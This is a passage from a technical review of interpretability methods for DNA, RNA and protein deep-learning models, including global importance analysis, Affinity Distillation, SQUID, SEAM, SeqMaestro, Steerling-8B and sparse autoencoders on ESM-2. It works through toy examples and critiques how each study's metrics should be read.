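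In nearly all 244 experiments, the network's output for a sequence with the protein's motif in the middle rose when GCGCGC was added near the 3′ end (the right-hand end as usually written). So many different proteins seem unlikely to share this preference. Koo and colleagues don't know the cause, but note that several steps of the RNAcompete procedure could produce the effect. If the procedure is the cause, the summary accurately describes the network and the dataset, but not the proteins. That could also help explain why networks trained on RNAcompete data outperform older methods by less when predicting binding in living cells.

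None of these four findings would appear in a list of motifs. Koo and colleagues believe that ResidualBind is more accurate because it uses spacing, folding and GC content, not because it learns better motifs. That is plausible, since simpler models can also add up motif copies, but the insertions show only that the network uses this information. Measuring how much each piece contributes to accuracy would require adding it to a simple model and seeing how much the model improves.

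Global importance analysis can also search for motifs. Koo and colleagues inserted every possible six-letter string at the centre of the backgrounds, and for RBFOX1 the highest-scoring string was UGCAUG. With 1,000 backgrounds, this takes about 4.1 million predictions per network. Each additional letter quadruples that number, so for longer patterns researchers need another method, such as attribution scores, to find candidates to insert.

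### From predicted reads to binding energies

A pattern's global importance has the same units as the network's output. For BPNet, Alexandari and colleagues used the logarithm of the predicted number of sequencing reads and asked whether the results correspond to a physical quantity.

Chemists describe how tightly a protein binds a sequence by the constant K_d, the protein concentration at which half the copies of the sequence are occupied. The difference in binding energy between a sequence and a reference sequence is

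ΔΔG = RT × ln( K_d of the sequence / K_d of the reference )

where RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. A sequence with a ΔΔG of 1 kcal/mol therefore binds about 5.4 times more weakly than the reference. When the protein is scarce, the occupied share of the copies is roughly the protein concentration divided by K_d, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line as ΔΔG rises. If read counts follow occupancy, a network that predicts their logarithm may have learned relative energies, mixed with the effects of whatever else is in the region.

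Affinity Distillation tries to separate the two by averaging. Alexandari and colleagues take DNA from regions left out of training and shuffle it while preserving the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring bases. They insert the sequence of interest at the centre of at least 100 of these backgrounds and average the change in the predicted log count. The predictions covered a wider range of binding strengths as the number of backgrounds rose from 1 to 100. They then convert the averages to kcal/mol using a straight line fitted to fewer than 1,000 laboratory measurements.

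The main test used two yeast proteins, Pho4 and Cbf1, that both bind CACGTG. *Comprehensive, high-resolution binding energy landscapes reveal context dependencies of transcription factor binding* had reported estimates of their binding energies for this core with every possible combination of five letters on each side, a total of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Changing the flanking letters often altered the binding energy as much as changing the core did.

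Alexandari and colleagues first trained BPNet networks on binding measured in a test tube, without the proteins that package DNA in a cell. Across all sequences, the correlation between predicted and measured binding energies was 0.89 for Pho4 and 0.77 for Cbf1. Most of these sequences do not occur in the yeast genome, so the networks could not have memorised them.

The network's averaged predictions agreed with the measured energies better than its training data did. Across 884 sequences that occur at Pho4's binding sites, the correlation with the energies was −0.73 for the raw read counts and −0.91 for the averaged predictions. (The correlations are negative because a higher energy means weaker binding.) A single region's count includes noise and the influence of neighbouring DNA, whereas the network could learn what thousands of regions had in common.

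The method also worked for networks trained on binding in living yeast, where DNA packaging and other proteins interfere. For Pho4, the raw counts had a correlation of only −0.41 with binding energies, while the method's averages had a correlation of −0.81.

### What the motif tables lose

To compare the networks with simpler summaries, Alexandari and colleagues scored the same 1,048,576 sequences with up to ten motifs from each of three programs: Weeder, STREME and TF-MoDISco. They converted every motif's scores to energies with the same calibration data. Weeder and STREME search for motifs directly in the DNA of the binding sites. The TF-MoDISco motifs came from contribution scores for the BPNet networks, so they are compared with the networks they summarize.

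The errors below are root mean squared errors in kcal/mol. Each program's error is the average over its motifs. The last row, calculated from the networks' errors and correlations, is the error from giving every sequence the same average energy.

| | Pho4, test tube | Cbf1, test tube | Pho4, living cells | Cbf1, living cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, by Affinity Distillation | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.253 | 0.373 |
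| TF-MoDISco motifs | 0.391 | 0.610 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| Weeder motifs | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.392 | 0.517 |
| STREME motifs | 0.433 | 0.581 | 0.418 | 0.608 |
| Same energy for every sequence | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

For Pho4 in the test tube, an error of 0.204 kcal/mol means the predicted binding strength is typically off by a factor of 1.4, and an error of 0.391 means a factor of 1.9. The difference looks larger in the last row, where a TF-MoDISco motif with the average error explains only about 23% of the variation in Pho4's energies, while the network explains 79%. For Cbf1, the figures are 9% and 59%. On this test, the motifs from the networks were hardly better than Weeder's for Pho4 and worse for Cbf1, so they retained almost none of the networks' advantage.

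The gap is much smaller for the networks trained on data from living cells. For Pho4, a TF-MoDISco motif with the average error explains about 46% of the variation, compared with 67% for the network. For Cbf1, the figures are 57% and 66%. It is unclear why the gap is smaller. The proteins and test sequences are the same, so the size of the loss must depend on the particular network and on how the motif extraction turned out. The difference between 0.204 and 0.391 is therefore not a general measure of the accuracy lost by reducing a network to motifs.

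The test's design also makes the tables look worse than they might in practice. All the sequences contain a perfect CACGTG and differ only in their flanks, but the researchers trimmed the flanks of the TF-MoDISco motifs by the program's default rule. A table trimmed to CACGTG alone would give nearly every sequence the same score and do no better than the last row. The averages also include any listed motifs that describe other proteins, although for Pho4 no single motif came close to the network. The test scored one motif at a time, while a person reading the list could combine several.

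Trimming can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was even larger in a test that changed the motif itself. Alexandari and colleagues measured how strongly the human glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to stress hormones, binds 188 sequences, many with changes within the binding site or in the distance between its two halves. Affinity Distillation had an error of 0.414 kcal/mol, compared with an average of 1.12 kcal/mol for the TF-MoDISco motifs.

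Part of the reason is that once a few changes have ruined a site, the protein still sticks weakly to the DNA, and further changes make little difference. A model that adds a separate penalty for each change keeps predicting weaker binding, while the network's predictions levelled off, as the measurements did.

Much of what the tables lose could probably fit into another readable form. Adding a floor takes one extra number. For Pho4 and Cbf1, Le and colleagues found that the effects of pairs of letters explained nearly all the variation in binding, although interactions between letters mattered more for Cbf1. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* also found interactions involving Cbf1's flanks. For the human protein KLF1, *Thermodynamic principles link in vitro transcription factor affinities to single-molecule chromatin states*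 (2025) reports that flanking letters changed binding strength up to 40-fold, and that a linear energy model captured these effects. The problem seems to be more that a short motif table has no place for the flanks than that networks are unreadable.

One simple part of the missing flank information is that a T just before CACGTG favours Cbf1, while a C or G favours Pho4. On 20,414 pieces of DNA, Affinity Distillation's predictions of the preference for one protein over the other had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured preference. The correlation was 0.18 for Weeder, the motif program that had best predicted each protein's binding separately.

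All these errors measure distance from laboratory measurements rather than from the network's predictions. If a network had learned something false about a flanking letter, a table that left it out could match the measurements better but the network's predictions less well. The tables and the network must differ, because their errors do, but the gap between those errors doesn't show by how much.

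The correlations put limits on it, much as accuracies did for phrase lists. If the network has a correlation of r₁ with the measured energies and a table has one of r₂, their correlation r with each other must satisfy

r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] ≤ r ≤ r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For Pho4 in the test tube, r₁ is 0.89, and a table with the average error has an r₂ of about 0.48. The table's correlation with the network is therefore between 0.03 and 0.83. At best, the table leaves about 31% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained, and at worst nearly all of it. Alexandari and colleagues had both sets of scores for every sequence, so they could have measured the table's fidelity to the network by correlating them, without further experiments.

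### Backgrounds unlike the training data

A common objection to these methods is that the network was never trained on random sequences with a motif in the middle. Its output may accurately show what it computes on these sequences but still be a poor guide to how it treats real DNA. Koo and colleagues warn that such a mismatch between the inserted sequences and the training data can produce misleading results.

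Koo and colleagues' own results barely changed across the seven kinds of background, which is reassuring about ResidualBind. But they acknowledge that the choice may have made so little difference because RNAcompete sequences are designed to be diverse, so random RNA is close to what the network was trained on. Networks trained on genomes don't have that advantage, and BPNet's usual training data in the Affinity Distillation study consisted only of regions around binding sites. Madsen and colleagues' strict definition accepts only interventions that the model was trained or prepared for, so insertion into shuffled DNA would not count as a valid test of such a network.

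Some errors cancel if every pattern is inserted into the same backgrounds. The average output without a pattern is then the same for every pattern, so an error in it shifts every score equally, and the calibration removes the shift. The ranking of patterns is wrong only if the backgrounds distort some patterns' effects more than others.

Agreement with laboratory measurements is stronger evidence. The outputs for shuffled DNA had a correlation of 0.89 with a million measured energies, which they would not have had if they were meaningless. But this supports the method only for patterns like the ones in the test. Alexandari and colleagues also tried short tandem repeats, in which a few letters repeat many times next to a binding site. Such repeats are shorter and rarer in yeast than in mammals, and for Pho4 the correlation between predicted and measured energies fell to 0.42.

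They raised it to 0.61 by retraining the network with some unbound regions added to its data. That improved the network, but it does not resolve the objection for the original one, because retraining does not change whatever the original had learned about repeats.

The background can also be real DNA. *TSPTFBS 2.0* inserted motifs at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the plant protein doesn't bind, and averaged over both positions and sequences. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* used genes with moderate activity, which presumably leaves room for the prediction to rise or fall. Liu and colleagues tested 138 pairs of motifs in 189 human cell types, with 100 background sequences from each cell type and five retrained networks.

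Real backgrounds also have a disadvantage, because they contain patterns the researcher doesn't know about. If most backgrounds already had G and A at positions 2 and 3, TA would appear to have no effect on the toy network's output. Shuffling removes such patterns but makes the sequences less natural. It makes sense to try several kinds of background, as Koo and colleagues recommend, and to use any differences between the results to learn how the pattern's effect depends on context.

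Researchers can also avoid artificial backgrounds by removing a motif from a sequence that naturally contains it, which Schreiber describes as the conceptual opposite of insertion. Liu and colleagues did this with 1,000 natural copies of each of several motifs, drawn equally from weak and strong matches. At each position in the motif, they substituted the letter whose hypothetical DeepLIFT score was closest to zero. The edit therefore depends on attribution scores, and where those are wrong, it could leave part of the motif's effect in place or add a new effect.

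## Short explicit models: SQUID, SEAM and SeqMaestro

A short formula can include a ceiling on the output and a comparison between two regions, which a motif table cannot. Researchers can fit such a formula to a network's outputs, which makes it a surrogate for the network, or directly to laboratory data. The two kinds of formula may look the same, but only a surrogate can be judged by how faithfully it describes a network.

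### SQUID: a formula for one stretch of DNA

SQUID fits simple models, called surrogates, to networks that predict the activity of DNA. A researcher picks one stretch of DNA, makes a library of mutated copies, runs the network on every copy, and fits a surrogate that predicts the network's outputs from the DNA letters. Nagai and colleagues describe additive, pairwise and biophysical surrogates. An additive surrogate gives each letter at each position its own effect. A pairwise surrogate adds an effect for each combination of two letters. A biophysical surrogate models a physical process, for example by passing the sum of the effects through a curve that levels off as a binding site fills up.

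The toy network, which gives the letters of GATA 4, 2, 1 and 1 points up to a ceiling of 6, shows how these choices matter. Suppose we make a library from CGATAG by replacing each of those four letters, independently, with one that earns nothing, and then fit the additive form by least squares. The result depends on how often we replace them:

| | 10% of letters replaced | 50% of letters replaced |
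|---|---|---|
| Effect of G | 2.38 | 3.50 |
| Effect of first A | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| Effect of T | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Effect of second A | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Variation in the output explained | 91% | 96% |
| Prediction for CGATAG (true output 6) | 6.06 | 7.00 |
| Prediction with all four replaced (true output 0) | 2.92 | 0.50 |

At a mutation rate of 10%, about 95% of the copies have lost at most one of the four letters, so the surrogate's effects are close to the in silico mutagenesis scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. At 50%, they are close to the integrated gradients scores of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. This fits Nagai and colleagues' remark that the parameters of an additive surrogate resemble attribution scores. Because the effects depend on the mutation rate, they are hard to interpret unless the rate is known.

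The surrogate from the 50% library explains more of the variation, but it is off by one point on CGATAG, the sequence it was supposed to explain. Adding pairwise effects raises the variation explained to 99% and lowers the prediction for CGATAG to 6.25. A biophysical form with only five parameters, four weights and a ceiling, reproduces the network exactly. Using the right form is therefore more effective than adding parameters, although nobody knows the right form for a real network in advance.

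Pairwise effects are also easy to misread. In the 50% library, restoring the first A adds 2 points when the G is missing, but an average of only 1 point when the G is present. This difference comes from the network's ceiling on the total, which makes G and A appear to interact even though the network has no rule about that pair. Nagai and colleagues warn that apparent interactions can arise in this way.

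The numbers themselves are also ambiguous. We could add 1 to the effect of the G and subtract 1 from all four pairwise effects that link it to a letter at position 3. Every prediction would stay the same, because position 3 always has exactly one letter. Gauge-fixing methods remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention for dividing the total between single letters and pairs.

The computation required limits SQUID to selected stretches of DNA. For 100 letters, the additive form has 300 effects, since each position has three alternatives to the original letter. The pairwise form adds 44,550 more, and the network must process enough mutated copies to estimate these effects. Each summary is local, so a good fit at one place in the genome doesn't guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

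### SEAM: grouping the attribution maps of mutants

SEAM also starts from a library of mutated copies of one sequence. It computes a full attribution map for each copy and groups the maps that look alike. TF-MoDISco, by contrast, groups short stretches from many places in the genome. In the toy network, in silico mutagenesis gives these maps for CGATAG and three of its mutants:

| Sequence | Letter lost | G | First A | T | Second A |
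|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGATAG | None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CGACAG | T | 3 | 1 | – | 0 |
| CGCTAG | First A | 4 | – | 1 | 1 |
| CCATAG | G | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |

By itself, the map of CGATAG suggests that only the G matters. In the last two rows, the total no longer exceeds the ceiling, and every remaining letter contributes its full amount. Grouping the maps could therefore separate sequences whose totals exceed the ceiling from the others, and so reveal that the network has a ceiling.

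Nagai and colleagues report that, in real networks, SEAM shows which regulatory mechanisms a sequence can reach through a few key mutations, including new motifs created by a mutation and cooperation or competition between motifs. The groups depend on the attribution scores, so errors in the scores carry over to the groups. The groups also make no predictions by themselves, so their fidelity can't be measured until someone adds a rule that predicts the network's output from them.

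### SeqMaestro: readable models fitted to data

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) fits readable models directly to labelled DNA or RNA sequences. Simple models can't use raw strings, so the program first converts each sequence into features, in the older sense of numbers calculated from the input, not entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

| Type of feature | What it records | Example |
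|---|---|---|
| Positional | Whether a given letter is at a given position | 1 if there is a T at position 129, otherwise 0 |
| Pattern-based | How often a short string occurs | The number of times CTTTGT occurs |
| Programmatic | The result of a short program | The CpG ratio |

A CpG is a C followed directly by a G, and the CpG ratio compares the number of CpGs with the number expected by chance:

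CpG ratio = (number of CpGs × sequence length) / (number of Cs × number of Gs)

A 200-letter sequence with 50 Cs, 50 Gs and 10 CpGs has a ratio of 0.8, so it has about 20% fewer CpGs than expected by chance.

There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a language model, GPT-5.4, proposes them. It can write them in one batch, revise them over five rounds based on which ones the fitted model used, or propose new ones at each branch of a growing decision tree. Fitting to the data then determines which features stay.

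The program fits several kinds of readable model: weighted sums, additive models that give each feature its own curve, decision trees, and formulas found by symbolic regression, which automatically searches through mathematical expressions. To cut each model to ten features, it first drops those with no importance, then the weakest quarter at a time until 30 or fewer remain, and then the weakest one at a time. It refits the model after every step.

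The program then runs three reliability checks. The stability check repeats the selection on 100 random halves of the data and records how often each feature is selected again. The association check uses sequences held back until the end, and tests whether each feature alone is related to the label by comparing the result with 100,000 random shuffles of the labels. The necessity check removes one feature from the ten-feature model, refits the model, and measures whether its predictions on the held-back sequences get worse.

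The stability check comes with a bound on false discoveries. Suppose each run selects q of p candidate features, and we accept features that return in at least a share τ of the runs. Some accepted features may be ones that the procedure would select no more often than chance. The expected number of these is at most

q² / [(2τ − 1) × p]

With 10 features selected from 404 candidates and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 0.31. With only 20 candidates, it is 6.25, which is too weak to be useful. The necessity check can fail when two features carry the same information, because both can appear unnecessary. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can pass all three checks and still be a proxy for something nobody measured.

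### Polycomb sites and PTBP1 exons

Polycomb proteins silence genes by marking the proteins that package DNA. When researchers block the marking enzyme with a drug and then remove the drug, the marks return to some sites early and spread to others later. Saveliev and colleagues used SeqMaestro to distinguish 1,860 early sites from 3,929 late ones in mouse embryonic stem cells, using 200 letters of DNA around each.

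The best ten-feature models reached an AUC of 0.87. CpG density alone reached 0.84, so the other features added little. Models with only positional features reached 0.64 and had no stable features, presumably because CpGs matter throughout the window rather than at fixed positions. Biologists already knew that DNA rich in CpGs attracts Polycomb proteins, so this was a test of the method. GPT-5.4's training data might have included this fact too, but a linear model that used only positions and short strings also selected CpG density.

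In a second run, with the name Polycomb withheld from the language model, SeqMaestro predicted how quickly the marks returned to the early sites of each region. CpG density was again the main feature, but the best ten-feature model explained only 7.6% of the variation. CpG density therefore separates early sites from late ones fairly well but explains little of the difference in speed among the early sites.

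PTBP1 is a protein that affects splicing, in which cells cut introns out of RNA and join the remaining pieces, the exons. Depending on where it binds, PTBP1 can make the cell leave an exon out (silencing) or include it more often (enhancement). SeqMaestro's task was to predict which effect PTBP1 has on each of 883 exons, given 100 letters of intron on each side.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| SeqMaestro, ten features | 0.875 |
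| Convolutional network | 0.862 |
| Ten known motifs | 0.725 |
| Three TF-MoDISco motifs from the network | 0.722 |

SeqMaestro's model has 305 parameters and the network has 613,249. With only 178 test exons, the difference between their scores could easily be chance. PTBP1 binds stretches rich in C and U, which usually silence the exon when they come before it and often enhance it when they come after it. The motif models counted matches in both introns together and so lost this difference, which explains the larger gap between their scores and SeqMaestro's. SeqMaestro could compare the two introns. One of its decision trees first checks whether the intron before the exon contains at least five more CUs than the intron after it. When it does, 79% of exons are silenced, compared with 48% overall.

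The task description named PTBP1, so GPT-5.4 could have reproduced this rule from the literature. But when Saveliev and colleagues withheld the name, the best ten-feature model scored 0.878 and used the same pattern.

The comparison measures how well each model predicts splicing, not how faithfully it describes the network. TF-MoDISco's motifs could accurately describe what the network responds to and still predict splicing poorly when counted without regard to position. The network's attribution scores showed that C and U before the exon favoured silencing, while G just after it favoured inclusion, so the positional information was available until the final count discarded it. Counting each motif separately in the two introns would have tested the motifs more fairly.

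SeqMaestro's ten-feature models matched or beat the convolutional network on five of the seven datasets, each of which had fewer than 6,000 training sequences. The network did better on the one large dataset, scoring 0.984 to SeqMaestro's 0.960. That dataset had about 350,000 training sequences, and the task was to predict where an enzyme pauses as it copies DNA into RNA. With enough data, networks may well learn patterns that ten features can't represent.

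### SeqMaestro as a surrogate for AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome is a large network from Google DeepMind that predicts many kinds of laboratory measurement from DNA. Saveliev and colleagues studied it with 8,684 stretches of DNA that are accessible in human embryos, half in the brain and half in the limbs. They matched the two groups on G and C content and on the CpG ratio, and left out DNA near the starts of genes.

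The first task was to predict the tissue, which is a question about biology. A linear model with ten sequence features reached an AUC of 0.742. Its brain features included TAAT and ACAAAG, which resemble the binding sites of two families of transcription factors. Using ten of AlphaGenome's 1,617 protein-binding predictions as features instead raised the AUC to 0.888, but none of the ten was for a protein from either family. AlphaGenome's outputs predicted the tissue better but gave less indication of which proteins distinguish the tissues.

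In the final analysis, the target was one of AlphaGenome's own outputs, which made the readable model a surrogate. The output predicts, for neural cells, the signal of RNA polymerase II with a chemical mark associated with the start of transcription. SeqMaestro received the central 256 letters of each stretch and predicted log(1 + signal). It learned from 5,210 sequences, used another 1,738 to choose between models, and was scored on 1,736 more. The score is R², the share of the variation in AlphaGenome's output that the surrogate explains:

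| Surrogate | R² on test sequences |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of the four letters | 0.003 |
| Linear model with ten features | 0.170 |
| Boosted decision trees with all candidate features | 0.198 |

As Saveliev and colleagues conclude, the compact model captured much of the performance of the more flexible one (0.170 is 86% of 0.198), but neither describes AlphaGenome closely. The ten features leave 83% of the variation in AlphaGenome's output unexplained.

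The low R² of 0.17 is probably due in part to the surrogate's shorter input. AlphaGenome used 16,384 letters around each site, 64 times as many as SeqMaestro. If the central 256 letters determine only a fifth of the variation in AlphaGenome's predictions, 0.17 is close to the best possible R², but if they determine most of it, the surrogate is missing most of what AlphaGenome does with them. Running AlphaGenome with the same central letters in many different surrounding sequences would show how much of the variation those letters determine.

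The selected features suggest some hypotheses. TGACA and its reverse complement TGTCA resemble the binding site of MEIS proteins, one of which is prominent in the developing brain. A related string, TGACAG, was more strongly associated with AlphaGenome's output than any other six-letter string, and the association held within each tissue. But this evidence comes from natural sequences, where TGACAG may only accompany whatever AlphaGenome responds to. Inserting TGACAG into sequences and rerunning the network would test this directly.

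Symbolic regression produced a different surrogate with only four features:

prediction = C/3.23 − D + exp(S + 1.07 − E) + 1.46

C is the CpG ratio in the central 140 letters, and D measures how much richer the outer parts of the window are in A and T than its centre. S is the share of neighbouring letter pairs in the central 100 letters that are GC, CG, AT or TA. E is the number of times GGAA, GGAT, TTCC or ATCC occurs in the same 100 letters, divided by 100. These four strings resemble the binding sites of the ETS family of proteins.

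For an invented sequence with C = 0.3, D = 0.05, S = 0.2 and two ETS-like strings (E = 0.02), the prediction is 0.09 − 0.05 + 3.49 + 1.46 = 4.99. Without the ETS-like strings, it would be 5.06. Because S and E are inside the same exponential, each changes the size of the other's effect.

The formula is easy to check by hand, but it contains no MEIS-like feature. The ten-feature linear model scored best of the reduced models, so the formula presumably also explains no more than 17% of the variation. When surrogates explain so little, two readable ones can be quite different accounts of the same network, and there is little reason to believe the details of either.

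### Steerling-8B: a language model trained to be readable

Developers can also build a readable step into the network before training it. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. A separate program first labelled the model's training text with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from topics to aspects of style such as a formal tone.

The main change is near the end of the computation. An ordinary language model multiplies its final internal vector h by a vector W for each possible token to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

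h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for unlabelled concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is whatever remains. A token's score is then

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

and the first two terms divide further into one contribution per concept.

This division is exact because ε is defined as h − k − u, so it would hold even if k and u were random. Madsen and colleagues therefore add objectives that train k to match the concept labels, u to reconstruct what k leaves out, and both to carry different information. They also randomly drop parts of ε during training so that the model relies on it less.

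They measure the result by adding up the absolute sizes of the three terms and calculating the share that comes from k and u together, which averages 0.876. This share includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one, so it overstates how much of a prediction a person can read. If k contributes 1, u contributes 6 and ε contributes 1, the measure is 0.875, although the labelled concepts supply only an eighth of the score. Absolute values also hide cancellation. Contributions of 5, −5 and 1 give 0.91, although the concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from ε.

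Some evidence supports the concept names. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words most associated with each concept in the labelled text. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This test covered only the labelled text. For the model's own concept vectors, a language model compared each name with the tokens that the vector favoured most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

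Steerling-8B also learns to fill in hidden tokens, which helps it meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. They score input words by integrated gradients, which measures slopes along a path from a baseline to the word. The baseline is the mask, the special token that replaces a hidden one. Training covers both ends of that path but not the vectors in between. Replacing each word with the mask and rerunning the model would avoid this problem, but would require one run per word.

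One can test whether a concept has the expected effect by adding its vector to the model's internal states. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active, however strongly their vectors were added. Madsen and colleagues then added concept vectors in this way during a further stage of training. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average presence of the target concept in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25.

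The loss in performance from the concept step is difficult to isolate. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size range from 48.2 to 67.3 and average 57.8. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and their data and designs also differ. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept step and found only a small, fixed shift in how performance improved with computation.

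Learning from hidden tokens also caused a problem late in the main run. The training schedule hid most of the text, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The score recovered after the researchers changed the schedule.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off is that Madsen and colleagues kept ε. Removing it would make every prediction depend entirely on the concepts and raise the measure from 0.876 to 1, but when they tried this on a smaller model, performance dropped too much.

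## Sparse features in protein and DNA language models

Steerling-8B learned from text already labeled with concepts, but most protein and DNA language models learn by predicting hidden letters or the next letter in a sequence. Their training signal therefore comes from the sequence itself rather than from manual labels, as Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformer models in genomics*.

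Attribution methods have no obvious output to explain in a DNA language model. BPNet predicts the binding of a named protein, so a high score for a letter has a clear meaning. But a language model that reads 16,384 letters of DNA and predicts four probabilities at each position has 65,536 outputs, and none of them represents binding, splicing or anything else biologists have named. Researchers can instead use the predicted probabilities as scores, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's internal activations and name its features after the annotated sites they coincide with.

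### Predicted letters as scores

Chao, Magzoub and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, used the probabilities from a DNA model called Shorkie LM. It learned to predict hidden letters in 165 genomes of budding yeast and related fungi. To score a stretch of DNA, they hid 15% of its letters at a time until the model had predicted every position from the letters around it. They then calculated

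score of a letter = (p + ε) × log[ (p + ε) / p̄ ]

Here p is the letter's predicted probability, ε is a pseudocount of 0.0001, and p̄ is the average of p + ε over the four letters at that position. If the model gives G a probability of 0.91 and each of the other letters 0.03, then with natural logarithms G scores 1.18 and the others score −0.06. If all four letters have a probability of 0.25, they all score 0.

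Chao and colleagues describe p̄ as a local background frequency, but the four probabilities always add up to 1, so p̄ is 0.2501 everywhere. The formula therefore doesn't correct for yeast DNA containing more A and T than G and C. Where the model predicts only this usual excess, A and T still get slightly positive scores.

They ran tfmodisco-lite on these scores instead of attributions, with up to one million seqlets and the whole 16,384-letter window rather than the default 400 letters. The resulting motifs included the TATA element found near the start of many genes, binding sites for the proteins Cbf1 and Reb1, start codons and splice sites. The TATA, Cbf1 and Reb1 motifs were more common than random controls in promoters, the regulatory regions near the starts of genes.

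A high score means that the model can predict the letter from its surroundings. The score doesn't show what the letter does or which surrounding letters the prediction depends on. Start codons and protein-binding sites appear on the same list because both are predictable. Repeated DNA is also predictable, which is one reason to give it less weight in training, as Chao and colleagues did.

Shorkie, a second model that starts from Shorkie LM's weights and learns to predict gene activity, provided a check on some motifs. In silico mutagenesis measures how changes to the input sequence affect this labelled output. In the promoters of ribosomal protein genes, it highlighted the same two motifs as Shorkie LM's letter probabilities. In promoters of genes that help build ribosomes, it also found Abf1 and Reb1 sites that the probabilities did not highlight. The probabilities were therefore a good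 but incomplete guide to which motifs affected predicted activity.

The approach may work less well for human DNA. Nagai and colleagues argue that regulatory patterns are sparse there, so a model trained to predict DNA letters mostly learns background variation. They report that such models, when trained on whole genomes, often represent human regulatory regions less informatively than models trained on laboratory measurements.

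### Matching features to database concepts

An SAE works on the activations inside the model, so it does not need a labelled output. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. They used a small version with 8 million parameters and six layers. At each layer, the SAE converts the 320 activations for each residue (one amino acid in the chain) into 10,240 features.

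To name the features, Simon and Zou compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database that marks binding sites, domains and other regions. They scaled every feature so that its highest activation across 50,000 proteins was 1, and counted it as "on" wherever it exceeded a threshold. For each feature and concept, they tried five thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1:

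precision = "on" residues inside the annotation / all "on" residues

recall = annotated regions with at least one "on" residue / all annotated regions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is measured over residues and recall over whole regions, because features are often more specific than annotations. Feature 7653, for example, is active at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. Its precision is 100%, and its recall is 1.1% when measured by residue but 100% when measured by region.

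An invented protein of 20 residues shows the effect. The database marks two copies of a metal-binding site, at residues 4 to 9 and 14 to 17. A feature's activation is 0.9 at residue 5, 0.7 at residue 6, 0.65 at residue 12, 0.55 at residue 15, 0.1 at residue 19 and 0 elsewhere.

| Threshold | "On" residues | Precision | Recall by region | F1 | F1 if recall counted residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
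| 0 | 5, 6, 12, 15, 19 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 or 0.5 | 5, 6, 12, 15 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 5, 6, 12 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Simon and Zou accept a match if F1 exceeds 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The invented feature would then get the label "metal-binding site" with an F1 of 0.86, but it would get no label if recall counted residues instead of regions. Counting recall by region seems reasonable for finding specific features, but it makes the labels too broad. For example, a feature that marks two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain is labeled "Tyrosine recombinase domain".

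### Features compared with neurons

Simon and Zou report up to 2,548 features per layer that match a concept, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons. The features cover 143 concepts and the neurons 15. However, each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the matching shares are much closer, at about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. Even 25% may be too high, because according to the methods section they counted pairs of features and concepts, so a feature with two labels could count twice. Elsewhere, they put the labelled share below 20%.

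As a control, they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the original matches depend on what ESM-2 had learned. Hundreds of the new features still matched single amino acids, so features this simple can appear even when the model's learned weights are scrambled. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports features for single DNA letters and for known binding sites in the DNA model HyenaDNA. The binding-site features are therefore better evidence that the model learned something.

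Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, compared features and neurons with a different measure. For each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, they found the single unit that best separated annotated residues from other residues in the same proteins, then measured its AUC on held-out proteins. They also tested "meta-neurons", the internal units of a separate network trained to turn random noise into realistic ESM-2 activations.

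| Average AUC of the best single unit | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | ESM-2, 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features from Simon and Zou's project | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| The activations that the SAE rewrites | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| Neurons in ESM-2's feedforward layers | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 |

Simon and Zou used activations like those in the second row as neurons, and here they do about as well as the SAE features. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different measures. Feature 7653 would have an AUC of only about 0.51 for its domain, because it is inactive on almost all of the domain's residues and so can't distinguish them from the rest of the protein. Units that cover a whole concept score better on AUC, while units that reliably mark a small part of it can also score well on Simon and Zou's F1. The large advantage of SAE features over neurons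 is therefore specific to tests like that F1.

### Features in Evo 2

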